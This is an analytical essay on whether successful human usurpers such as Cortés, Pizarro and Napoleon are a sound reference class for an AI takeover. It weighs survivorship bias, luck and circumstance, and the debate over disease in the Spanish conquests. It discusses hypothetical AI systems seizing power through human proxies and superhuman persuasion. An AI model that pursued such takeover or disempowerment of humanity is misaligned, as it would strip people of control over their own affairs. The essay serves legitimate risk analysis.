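# Are famous successful usurpers the right reference class for a highly capable AI?

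## The argument from famous usurpers and the terms of the dispute

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power for themselves and humanity loses control. Because there is no precedent, people who think it could happen often argue from human history. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire after landing with a few hundred Spaniards, Napoleon rose from artillery officer to emperor, Lenin took Russia at the head of a minority party, and Hitler went from obscure agitator to dictator of Germany. They reason that if people could do this, a machine that plans and persuades better than any person could do it too. Critics object that these men are famous because they won, so their cases are a poor guide to how likely such attempts are to succeed.

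A usurper here is someone who takes supreme power without a recognised right to it, whether by plot, revolution or conquest. A highly capable AI is a hypothetical system that outdoes the best humans at most mental tasks, including strategy and persuasion. Many writers call this artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

### What a takeover would be, and why people look to history for it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity by doing so. This excludes cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power for themselves, and cases where the world gradually becomes too complex for people to steer. By power he means, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or general-purpose technology. He distinguishes three losses that humans could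 suffer: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a decent life; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over where civilisation goes.

These distinctions matter for the historical argument because a human usurper achieves at most the first two. Napoleon dominated France, but humans still decided what happened there. So the precedents bear on only one stage of a takeover, getting control of a state, and the rest needs its own argument. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives a short one. It argues that twentieth-century dictators had enough power to make their subjects build whatever the military needed, including Stalin's atomic bomb, and that the same degree of power would be enough for an AI that planned to do without humans later.

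The argument from usurpers also assumes that an AI would have some motive to take control, and concerns only whether an AI that tried would succeed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual account of that motive, which is that AI systems that can outsmart humans, and whose goals conflict with human interests, may prefer a world in which they are fully in control.

Cases like Cortés are worth consulting partly because direct evidence about AI takeover is thin, so anyone thinking about it has to draw on evidence from elsewhere. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running unaided. They judged loss of control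 "weakly plausible" on this evidence, which is a rating of the evidence's quality and not an estimate of probability. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over from the laboratory to the real world, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

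The other reason is rhetorical. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, observes that warnings about superintelligence are easy to dismiss as fearmongering because none has ever existed. To counter this, it pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases of the same pattern. Under takeover it lists Cortés, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, the Norman knights, the Bolsheviks, Napoleon, Julius Caesar, Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great, all of whom won power, though some did not keep it.

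Other writers pick cases to suit the kind of takeover they fear. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, cites Hitler and Putin, who first gained power through democratic processes and then gradually removed the checks on their power. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about humans seizing power with AI's help, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

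The simplest version of the argument is in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*. Its author was debating a friend who thought power has something like an efficient market, where people notice attempts to grab it, adapt and push back. The author pointed to historical figures and replied, "if he could do it so can an ASI!" The AI would not need to hold office itself, because it could choose one or more human proxies and help them take over a nation.

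Kokotajlo (2020) develops this idea in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, had by 1513 completed a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo, who warns that he is no historian, thinks that technology explains part of this and that the missing factor was "strategic and diplomatic cunning" that was better than the locals', but not enormously so. On this view, an AI with a similar edge over its opponents might do something similar without any god-like inventions.

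The argument has three premises. The first is that some humans with a tiny share of the available resources have taken over states. The second is that they did so largely through abilities such as planning, persuasion and alliance-building. The third is that a highly capable AI would have more of those abilities than they had. The conclusion is that such an AI could take over a state. Historians broadly accept the first premise, so the dispute is over "largely" in the second and "could" in the conclusion.

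### Winners as a sample

Anyone who estimates the chance of a new event from past ones has to decide which past ones to count. Those cases are the reference class, and the share of them that had the outcome in question is the base rate. Suppose a student wants to leave university and start a company, and wonders how likely she is to build a firm worth a billion dollars. If her reference class is the famous founders who dropped out, the base rate is 100 per cent, because they were selected for their success. If it is all start-ups, the base rate is far lower. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses a rough estimate of one in a thousand.

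Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that passed a filter, such as the winners. The business magazine Entrepreneur illustrates it with university dropouts, noting that the public hears constantly about the few dozen who got rich and never about the millions who did not.

Examples chosen for their success can sway people even when they know how the examples were chosen. Lifchits and colleagues showed people five very successful companies, among them Facebook and Spotify, that each had one founder with a degree and another who had dropped out. Some participants saw only the graduates' names, some saw only the dropouts', and some saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar company, with a dollar's bonus if the chosen founder succeeded. Of those who had seen graduates, 87 per cent bet on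 the graduate, compared with 47 per cent of those who had seen no examples and 32 per cent of those who had seen dropouts. The analysis covered only people who had correctly confirmed that the examples were hand-picked, and many of them still wrote causal explanations for their choice. These were online workers betting small sums on a question that most of them knew little about, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people who argue about AI for a living. Still, knowing that conquerors are rare probably isn't enough to make someone who reads five biographies of conquerors discount them properly.

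### Two probabilities

The argument from usurpers depends on how often highly skilled people succeed when they try to seize power, or P(success | skill). Biographies of winners instead give P(skill | success), the chance that someone who succeeded was highly skilled. These probabilities can be very different. The invented counts below describe two worlds, each with a thousand attempts to seize power, that differ only in how many highly skilled people tried and failed.

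| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled, succeeded | 9 | 9 |
| Highly skilled, failed | 91 | 3 |
| Others, succeeded | 1 | 1 |
| Others, failed | 899 | 987 |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of winners who were highly skilled | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the highly skilled who won | 9% | 75% |

A library of winners' biographies would look the same in both worlds: ten books, nine of them about brilliant strategists. The overall base rate is also the same, ten in a thousand. Yet a brilliant strategist in World B will probably win, and one in World A will almost certainly end up dead or in exile. Bayes' theorem makes the missing quantity explicit:

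P(success | skill) = P(skill | success) × P(success) / P(skill)

The chance that a highly skilled person's attempt succeeds is 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.09, in World A and 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.012, or 0.75, in World B. The results differ because of P(skill), the share of all attempts that highly skilled people made, and we can't learn that share from books about winners.

The winners still provide some evidence. In both worlds the highly skilled do far better than everyone else, by a factor of about 80 even in World A. Lifchits and colleagues give the general rule that if a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, success is more likely with the feature than without it. So a historian who found that successful usurpers were abler than usurpers in general could conclude that ability helps. He would need a representative set of winners, not just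 a handful of famous ones, and some knowledge of the people who lost. Even then, he would know only that skill raises the odds of success, which could still be low.

Choosing cases because they succeeded is selecting on the outcome. In the table it means reading only the two rows of successes. Choosing cases because the actor was skilled, whether or not he won, is selecting on skill, and it means reading both rows for the highly skilled, including the 91 failures or the 3. Only this second procedure yields P(success | skill). It also requires some way of telling who was skilled that does not rely on who won, which is much harder for a sixteenth-century adventurer than for a chess player. (Lifchits and colleagues criticise something they call selection on the independent variable. They mean picking out whichever feature suits the story, and this is a different fault.)

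Selecting on the outcome can be sound when successes are very rare, if researchers collect them all, draw a random sample of the failures and adjust their estimates for the unequal sampling. The usual lists of usurpers include no random sample of failures.

Conditioning on an outcome can also select for traits other than ability. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that, to judge whether a human or an AI would be the worse ruler of the world, we should compare a human who would actually seize power with an AI that did, rather than the average human with the average AI. People who would seize power are more likely than most to be callous and manipulative, while an AI's takeover suggests that its makers' attempts to keep it in check had failed.

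### What "could" means

"It has been done" is an existence claim, while "it usually works" and "it works one time in twenty" are frequency claims. A single success proves that seizing a state is possible, but it is very weak evidence about how often attempts succeed. If each attempt had only a one in a thousand chance, the probability of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts would be about 63 per cent. A success like Napoleon's could therefore well have occurred even if his odds had been very poor.

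Kokotajlo's main conclusion is an existence claim. He writes that the cases show it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, and that this makes takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances less implausible than some people think. One clear case would go a long way towards establishing this modest claim, which counts against the view that a usurper must start with overwhelming force. He makes a stronger claim, about frequency, when he denies cherry-picking on the ground that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts behind their few successes. That claim needs a count of failed expeditions, which he does not give.

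*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly argues that "we know it is possible because humans have done it". Its author later concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, but still expects that existing political systems would not hold against a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, after describing how Hitler and Putin rose, says that "nothing is stopping AI from taking a similar path". The examples alone do not establish these conclusions. A possible danger should be taken seriously, but how much to spend on preventing it depends on how likely it is.

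### Skill, circumstance and luck

Even a complete count of attempts would not separate the effects of skill, circumstance and luck. Skill is any quality of the actor that raises the chance of success across many different situations. Circumstance covers conditions that exist before the attempt begins and that the actor did not create, such as a war, a collapsing state or an office he already holds. Luck covers chance events during the attempt that he neither caused nor could foresee.

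Kokotajlo's account of Cortés includes circumstance, skill and luck. Many of the peoples under Aztec rule resented it before any Spaniard arrived, which is circumstance. Cortés turned that resentment into an alliance, which looks like skill, and by the final assault on the capital in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Smallpox swept the country in the middle of the campaign, killing many on every side and spreading chaos. This was luck for Cortés, because although Europeans had carried the disease across the Atlantic, he did not plan the epidemic and could not have predicted its timing. How much weight each factor deserves is disputed. Kokotajlo restricted his lesson to "times of chaos & disruption" after readers pressed him on disease, then withdrew the restriction after reading three history books.

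Separating skill, circumstances and luck matters because they do not transfer to an AI in the same way. An AI might have Cortés's skill, or much more of it, if greater intelligence brings skill at conquest. It would not inherit his luck or his circumstances, and would have to find or create favorable circumstances of its own.

### Three positions

Critics hold that famous usurpers are a sample selected for success, so their careers are weak evidence of the chances of anyone who tries what they did. Defenders give the upper-tail reply, which is that a highly capable AI belongs with the most skilled actors, so choosing skilled cases does not bias the comparison. A third camp holds that an AI differs so much from any human plotter that no set of human cases, even one that includes failed usurpers, fits it well.

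## The critics' case: they are remembered because they won

In 1521, the year Cortés took the Aztec capital, another Spaniard, Juan Ponce de León, tried to found a colony in Florida. The people living there fought him off, and he died of a wound from the fighting. He had already led the conquest of Puerto Rico. But he is missing from the usual lists of precedents for AI takeover, and critics think omissions like this make the lists nearly worthless for estimating how often such ventures succeed.

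### The expeditions nobody counted

A reader raised this objection with Kokotajlo soon after he published his essay on the conquistadors in 2020. Citing Ponce de León, the reader told him that appeals to the charisma and diplomatic acumen of individual leaders amounted to "an argument to sample bias". The reader did not entirely reject the "great man" view of history, on which exceptional individuals drive events, but objected that it depends on the personal gifts of whoever happens to be in charge, and so on chance. Refuting the objection would take "a careful catalog and analysis of every militarized new world expedition", including the ones that failed.

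Nobody in the dispute had such a catalogue, so Kokotajlo had to guess. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the transcript of a June 2020 talk, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Counting those as failures and the conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas as successes gives a success rate between one in seven and one in four. In his reply to the reader, he guessed that there were one or two failures of similar size for every success, which gives a rate between one in three and one in two. He also noted that the two greatest American empires both fell to the Spanish at the first attempt, a rate of two out of two. The success rate for the same events therefore ranges from 14 to 100 per cent, depending on what counts as an attempt.

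Which failed expeditions to count depends on the question. Parties that starved in the wilderness never met an empire, so they are no evidence of how a few hundred Spaniards fared when they did meet one. But they matter a lot for estimating how often ambitious adventurers ended up ruling anything. An AI that first had to find a state open to seizure would be more like an adventurer setting sail than like Cortés already ashore in Mexico.

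The winners also came close to failing. Kokotajlo said that Cortés and Pizarro very nearly starved too, and that the conquistadors came near to annihilation on several occasions. If one of those occasions had gone the other way, Cortés would now be about as obscure as the men who starved, even though his abilities would have been the same. Success also changes what people remember. Walter Ralegh, an Englishman who tried to emulate the Spaniards, listed the shipwrecks, famines, mutinies and defeats they had suffered, and thought they had won enough provinces "to bury the remembrance of all dangers past".

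Kokotajlo's search for a third case illustrates the problem. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories, and found Afonso after twenty minutes of searching online. The prediction came true, which counts for something, but he was looking for another conqueror, and such a search is unlikely to turn up failed expeditions. He later suggested studying Genghis Khan, Alexander and Napoleon to see how much luck contributed to their success, but all three were also successful conquerors.

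A catalogue that showed fifty failures for every Cortés would refute the suggestion that such usurpers usually win, but not the claim that some have won, because Cortés would be in it.

The objection also does not establish that the true success rate is low, since a list of winners looks the same whether the odds are good or bad. Critics who think the odds are poor need a theory of why seizures of power succeed.

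### Trends and forces

One such theory credits the times instead of the man. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* rejects this theory, calling it "a sort of trends and forces theory of history". On this theory, Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte happened to live at times that could amplify their influence. People sometimes find themselves in that position but can't predictably steer themselves into it, so it may be impossible to engineer a rise to power reliably.

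A little arithmetic explains why this would do more damage than sample bias. Call favourable circumstances an opening. Then:

P(success | skill) = P(opening) × P(success | skill and opening) + P(no opening) × P(success | skill and no opening)

If critics are right that even great ability fails without an opening, the second half of the sum is close to zero, and the total can't be much higher than P(opening). Suppose, for illustration, that there is an opening for one attempt in twenty. An able usurper who wins half the time when there is an opening would succeed in about 2.5 per cent of all attempts, and a flawless one in about 5 per cent. Superhuman political ability would therefore add only about 2.5 percentage points.

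The calculation assumes that skilled plotters are no more likely than clumsy ones to act when there is an opening. Defenders dispute this, since a skilled plotter might wait for an opening or help to make one.

People who explain usurpations by trends and forces don't always say how much they think ability matters. On a moderate reading, a usurper needs an opening, and ability then decides who makes use of it. This would make a highly capable AI dangerous in a crisis and much less so in quiet times. On an extreme reading, the opening would have produced a usurper no matter who was around. If Bonaparte had died in Egypt, for example, another of France's many ambitious generals would have taken over in 1799. Biography could then explain at most who took power, and an AI's abilities would hardly affect whether anyone did. The extreme reading is very hard to test, because we can't observe what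 would have happened without Bonaparte.

The moderate reading gets some support from its opponents. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that existing checks on power have failed against "political geniuses during trying times", which concedes that the times matter. It also predicts that AI will bring trying times of its own, for example through unemployment. The essay describes a related objection, that even these dictators never fully took over because they still worked within a political economy and were constrained by other people. This objection seems less important, given what such rulers could still make their subjects build.

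Critics can also apply the theory to the conquistadors. The reader who raised Ponce de León argued that epidemics had made the Spaniards "the last coherent group standing in a sea of utter societal collapse", which would have been an overwhelming advantage even without better technology or organisation. The reader added that much smaller losses can wreck a state, and that a death rate of about a quarter was enough to stop the emperor Justinian's efforts to stabilise a wider Roman Empire. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had won battles and allies before the disease arrived.

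One point in his essay is more awkward for the usual argument. He thinks that three great conquerors from one small region in one generation can't be a coincidence, but that they can't all have been exceptional commanders either, because that would put too much innate talent in one place at one time. He credits their technology and their experience of earlier conquests instead. A critic can agree. If the success came from something that Spaniards and Portuguese of that generation shared, it was largely a product of time and place, and Cortés's personal brilliance explains less of it than people who cite him tend to assume. An AI could still have a shared advantage of this kind over its opponents, but that is a different argument from the one about genius.

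Some sceptics doubt that political genius exists in the way that chess genius does. A chess champion beats hundreds of opponents under the same rules, so we can measure her skill. Famous politicians rise to power once or twice, and it is hard to find good examples of someone doing it repeatedly in different political environments. The sceptics compare politics to sales, where they think a fairly low level of skill is enough and success then depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. If they are right, a far more intelligent plotter would have little advantage, because there is not much more skill to gain. But the shortage of repeat winners is weak evidence for this. A successful usurper usually stays where he is and a failed one often dies, so politics would produce few repeat winners even if talent mattered a great deal.

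### An efficient market for power

Other critics put more weight on rivals. In an efficient market, prices already reflect what traders know, so nobody can count on beating the market. When a share looks cheap, someone buys it and the price goes up. By analogy, if it were easy to seize power in some country, someone would already have done so.

The friend whose views appear in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* said that a computer can be working normally one minute and under an attacker's control the next, whereas people adapt to new tricks, and even to strange events they can't explain. They can adapt very quickly. On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew three airliners into buildings. Passengers on a fourth heard about the others by telephone and attacked their own hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field far from its target.

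People can get rich in an efficient market, but no method for doing so is dependable, and some of those who succeed will look like geniuses afterwards. Critics can likewise accept everything in Napoleon's biography and still deny that someone with his abilities should expect to repeat his career. This threatens the claim that great skill would be enough, because skill would help a usurper only as far as it put him ahead of his best-placed rivals, and only until they caught up.

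A commenter on the essay described the pursuit of power over others as a zero-sum game in which you fight everyone else on earth, including the people you want to rule. The commenter expected that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would join in and power would spread more evenly. Another commenter suggested that an unelected few who owned the expensive machinery could instead use it to concentrate power in their own hands.

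The comparison with finance fails in one important respect, because a usurper can stop others from correcting the mistake that gave him power. If a share has the wrong price for a day, someone loses a little money and the market carries on, but a state that is defenceless for a day may have a new ruler by evening, with the army and the police under his control. A market for power could therefore be efficient nearly all the time and still let a usurper in. The Incas got used to horses and later did better against the Spanish in open battle, but by then they had lost their empire.

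The critics' case also depends on what kind of efficiency they mean. If prices reflect only public information, an insider can still profit from private information. If they reflect all information, nobody has an edge. For the argument to cover a highly capable AI, the market for power would have to be efficient in the second sense, so that even an actor who saw openings no human could see would gain nothing from them. History can't establish this, because every past contender was human.

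One commenter on the essay extended the argument from politics to the human mind. They reasoned that persuasiveness has long affected how many children people have, so evolution has probably optimised it heavily, and AI should surpass humans at mathematics long before it does so at persuasion. The commenter was unsure, since language models could already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court.

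Newer evidence makes it unlikely that the best human persuaders are close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. Clark (2026), in issue 462 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, describes experiments in which AI remained more persuasive than elite debaters even after the debaters were coached. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. They concluded that its edge probably came from how fast it could produce text.

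This helps the critics less than it might seem, because nobody could hold a rogue AI to human typing speed. But these experiments did not test the usurper's task, which is harder than winning a conversation. He has to keep many people on his side for months while his rivals try to turn them against him.

Those rivals might have AI of their own. Some sceptics about AI takeover argue that the gap between competitors is what matters, and that a small system acting without backing would have to compete for resources with much larger, government-funded ones. Such competition would be a real check if several comparable systems existed and the people in charge of them used them to resist. It would protect much less against a single system far ahead of the rest.

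## The defenders' reply: a highly capable AI belongs with the most skilled

Kokotajlo agreed with the reader who had raised Ponce de León that Cortés and Malinche, the Indigenous woman who interpreted for him, both seemed to have been unusually capable. But he thought this was "fine for my purposes", because he was drawing an analogy with AI that is smarter than humans. He wrote that an AI less capable than those two "is not the sort of AI I am worried about".

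This upper-tail reply has some force. The reader objected that conquests depend on the leader's skill, which is a good reason to expect little of an expedition picked at random, because its leader will probably be ordinary. But a highly capable AI is skilled by definition, so it makes sense to compare it with skilled leaders. Similarly, someone predicting how a chess grandmaster will do against a club player doesn't start from the average results of everyone who ever learned the game.

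### What the reply assumes

Kokotajlo gave the reply in a few sentences and didn't spell out its steps. It needs at least three premises:

1. A highly capable AI would have the skill that helped the famous winners, to the same degree or a higher one.
2. The winners won largely because of that skill.
3. Skill would do as much for an AI as it did for them.

If all three are true, the winners' careers are a fair guide to the AI's chances, and perhaps a cautious one.

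Each premise could be false. An AI might outdo everyone at mathematics and planning but lack the skills that win power, such as holding a coalition together. Successful usurpers might owe less to skill than their biographers think, either because luck matters so much that winning is weak evidence of skill, or because wars and collapsing states largely explain their success. And skill might help an AI less, or more, than it helped them if an AI is so unlike a human plotter that no human career resembles what it would attempt. A defender who conceded the importance of luck and circumstance could still argue that an AI would be able to wait for an opportunity or try many times.

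There is also a trade-off between saying that an AI would match the winners and saying that they won through skill. The luckier Cortés was, the less skill he needed. That would make it easier for an AI to match his skill, but doing so would also do less to help the AI succeed.

"Largely because of that skill" is ambiguous as well. It could mean that the winners would have lost without their skill, or that anyone with their skill would usually have won. Stories of brilliant escapes suggest that a less able leader would have died, but they don't rule out that most brilliant leaders died too. Defenders need the stronger claim that people as able as Cortés usually win.

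The reply answers only part of the objection, because it justifies choosing skilled leaders but not choosing only the skilled leaders who won. The right comparison would include everyone as able as Cortés, and some of them may have failed. Ponce de León, the conqueror of Puerto Rico, is a plausible example. Kokotajlo's guess of one or two failures for every success covers all such expeditions, whoever led them, so it doesn't show how often skilled leaders failed. Nobody in the discussion tried to work out how able the losers were.

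### How the conquistadors won

Kokotajlo wrote his essay against a view he had heard from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study the future of AI. He summarised it as the claim that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. His three conquerors took only regions, but they started from a tiny base. It doesn't matter here that he picked successful conquerors, because a few counterexamples are enough to cast doubt on a general rule.

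For the upper-tail reply, the campaigns also have to show that the winners won through skill. As Kokotajlo tells it, Cortés was defying his superiors. He destroyed his ships so that his roughly 500 men could not retreat, fought and bargained his way inland, and entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. He took the emperor hostage in the emperor's palace and ruled through him. A Spanish force twice the size of his then landed to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men guarding the emperor, marched to the coast, beat the force in a surprise attack, and took the survivors into his army. When he got back, Aztec rebels besieged him in the palace, and he lost many soldiers in the escape. He regrouped in Tlaxcala, a city that had been thinking of rebelling, and returned with the army that took Tenochtitlan in 1521.

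Much of this looks like skill. Kokotajlo later read a history and found that the Spaniards had won seven pitched battles against forces five to fifty times larger before they first reached the capital. He also found that a determined attack lasting several days could have wiped them out, and that two of the peoples who became their allies were each strong enough to mount one. He credited their survival to "skillful (and lucky) diplomacy".

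Pizarro's 168 men reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa just after he won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro promised he came in peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting, and spent the following months giving orders through him. He later ruled through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital.

Afonso de Albuquerque had more support from home than the other two, having helped the Portuguese king devise the plan in 1506 to seize ports around the Indian Ocean. His goal was also more modest, because holding strategic ports does not require ruling the empires behind them.

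Kokotajlo argued that luck could not account for all this, because the three conquerors came from one small region and dozens of lesser conquerors after them also did very well. He still had a worry, which he called "conspiracy-theory-esque", that the conquistadors might all have been lucky and that an anthropic selection effect might explain it, since we can only look back on histories that led to people like us. He didn't find this plausible, but the conquistadors did seem very lucky to him when he read their stories.

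The argument from three cases is weaker because the cases are not all independent. Pizarro modelled his strategy on that of Cortés, so a lucky win in Mexico would have improved Spanish chances in Peru. Afonso can't have copied either of them, because he had completed his plan by 1513, six years before Cortés landed.

Another reader offered Robert Clive as a further case. In 1756 Bengal's ruler captured Calcutta, the East India Company's trading settlement there, and the company sent Clive to retake it. Clive then conspired with Mir Jafar, the commander of the ruler's army, who changed sides along with much of the army at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. This is good evidence that a company's agent could gain control of a rich state largely by intrigue. But Clive succeeded, and the list already had many successful cases.

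### The disease objection

Matthew Barnett, another reader, made the most serious challenge to the idea that the conquistadors won through skill. Drawing on writers such as Jared Diamond, he argued that they won mainly because of Old World diseases, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. On some estimates, these diseases eventually killed 90 to 95 per cent of the native population of the Americas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed their emperor, his chosen heir and much of the court around 1526. Two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro arrived.

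Barnett also pointed to Africa, where Europeans could not conquer many states until the late nineteenth century, even though those states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or the Incas. Africans had resistance to Old World diseases, while Europeans there fell ill with malaria until they had quinine. He concluded that the conquistadors should lead people worried about AI to think about engineered pandemics instead of cunning.

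Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Barnett thought Afonso's case was too different to help, because Afonso mostly captured trading ports and because successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo answered that one of those ports, Malacca, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had.

He also argued that even a catastrophic epidemic would leave the conquerors far outnumbered. Suppose a small force with slightly better technology and cunning can conquer a region 10,000 times its size. If disease removes 90 per cent of the region's strength, the force has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as remarkable. And if the conquerors needed chaos to succeed, civil wars and ordinary wars create it fairly often.

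Barnett thought this misunderstood what epidemics do. A society that has lost 90 per cent of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command falls apart. In his view, even an Inca expedition to Spain could have taken Madrid if 90 per cent of the Spanish had died. The Aztecs and Incas also had no germ theory to explain what was happening, and the disease left many survivors disabled. As another reader summed up the disagreement, Kokotajlo thought a state that lost 90 per cent of its people would lose about 90 per cent of its power, while Barnett thought it would lose something like 99.9 per cent or more. On Barnett's figure, an empire that began 10,000 times stronger than the invaders would end up only ten times stronger. The seven pitched battles suggest that the Spaniards could handle odds like that without a political genius to lead them.

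Both men used a death rate of 90 per cent, but that is a poor figure for the years that matter. Kokotajlo recalled that the first epidemics killed about half the population and that later ones made up the rest, and Barnett himself cited 40 per cent for the Aztecs. The long-run figure is uncertain too, because it depends on how many people originally lived in the Americas. If a million people survived, a starting population of ten million means that 90 per cent died, but a starting population of four million means that 75 per cent did. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) points out that when a number has a plausible minimum but no maximum, people with big imaginations push the estimates up.

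Kokotajlo compared the first epidemics with the Black Death, which killed a third to a half of the people in the places it reached. He predicted that historians would find few cases of small bands of outsiders taking over European governments afterwards, though he admitted he had not studied the question. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Barnett, because the plague also killed Europe's neighbours, whereas the Spaniards in Mexico were largely immune to the diseases killing the people around them.

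The order of events is better evidence. Smallpox reached the Aztecs after Cortés had allied with the Tlaxcalans and the emperor had died, so the epidemic can't explain why the Tlaxcalans joined him or why the emperor let him in. Kokotajlo thought the disagreement came down to whether people would have allied with the conquistadors, or obeyed them, without the epidemic. He would concede if historians reported that disarray from disease had made people open to the Spaniards' offers.

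### What the history books said

Kokotajlo then read a 1,400-page volume containing William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of both conquests. Before reading it, he wrote down what he expected to find in it, in a follow-up post called *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He gave a probability for most of his predictions, so that he would be less tempted to rationalise afterwards, and then graded them after his reading.

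Kokotajlo had put an 80 per cent chance on coming to think that Cortés had a better than one in ten chance of winning without disease. He did, and thought the chance might even be above one in two. In Prescott's account, Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and he faced a revolt because his men had massacred nobles at a festival while he was away. Smallpox also killed people in Tlaxcala, including some of its leaders, so it weakened his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, disease mattered mostly because it had reduced the number of Inca troops and set off the civil war. Kokotajlo concluded that Pizarro would have done just as well against a smaller empire that had been through a bloody civil war but never an epidemic.

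That proviso is a concession. A civil war that began before Pizarro landed is circumstance, whether smallpox or a family quarrel started it.

The range for Cortés, from above 10 per cent to perhaps above 50, is the closest anyone in the discussion came to estimating how often a leader of his ability would succeed. At the low end of that range, he would usually have lost. The estimate is also one amateur's judgement after reading one narrative, much of which is based on Spanish accounts. Cortés had a strong incentive to tell his king that he had controlled Mexico before the revolt.

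A commenter told Kokotajlo that a history from that period was a poor guide, and that the famous events look different in newer work. On this view, Cortés and Pizarro brought down two fairly new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies, and most of the population came under Spanish control only much later. Kokotajlo kept the word "conqueror" because he cared about when the chance to drive out the invaders disappeared, even if the worst consequences came decades later.

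The same commenter mentioned that the Spaniards did much less well against the Maya, whose lands were already politically fragmented. This case is more useful than another successful conquest would be. The Maya faced the same kind of invader with similar equipment and the same diseases, so these can't easily explain the different result. Difficult terrain may be part of the reason. But invaders can also take hostage a ruler whom everyone obeys, while a region without one has to be conquered piece by piece, so skill at kidnapping emperors was of little use against the Maya.

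Recent historians tend to reject the terms in which Barnett and Kokotajlo argued. In a 1992 British Academy lecture, Hennessy (1993) called it perhaps the greatest challenge for historians to explain how a "handful of adventurers" subdued mighty empires. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight newer books, treats that question as misleading. The books examine how people of many backgrounds formed complicated alliances, each for their own reasons, and avoid the popular explanations based on technology and disease.

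If they are right, it is harder to credit the result to any one man's skill. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay similarly suggested that the Spaniards and their allies had been exploiting each other. In this account, the allies found a new way to defeat Tenochtitlan, then lost the struggle for power that followed. Whoever won that struggle would have looked cunning in hindsight.

### Exceptional commanders or experienced ones

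The upper-tail reply, that a dangerous AI would be exceptional just as Cortés was, fits badly with the essay it defends. In the essay, Kokotajlo argued that it would be too great a coincidence for all the conquerors to have been exceptional commanders, and credited their technology and experience instead. But when a reader charged him with sample bias, he accepted that Cortés was exceptional. If exceptional ability explains the victories, he has to accept the coincidence he rejected. If technology and experience explain them, the victories are weak evidence of what exceptional ability can achieve, and it matters less that an AI would be cleverer than Cortés.

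In his essay, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, but thinks they might have with an exceptional commander. So he seems to believe that great ability can make up for missing experience. He suggests the same about AI, conceding that presumably no AI would have practice at taking over the world, but that "perhaps an intelligence advantage" would bring the same benefits as experience.

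A lot depends on that "perhaps", and the cases barely test it, because all three men had experience to draw on. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. Before setting out, Pizarro interviewed Cortés, while the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. Cortés comes closest to a test, because he had only rumours of a rich empire and had to learn its politics as he went, which he did quickly. But he had spent years in the Spanish Caribbean, where his countrymen had already made several conquests.

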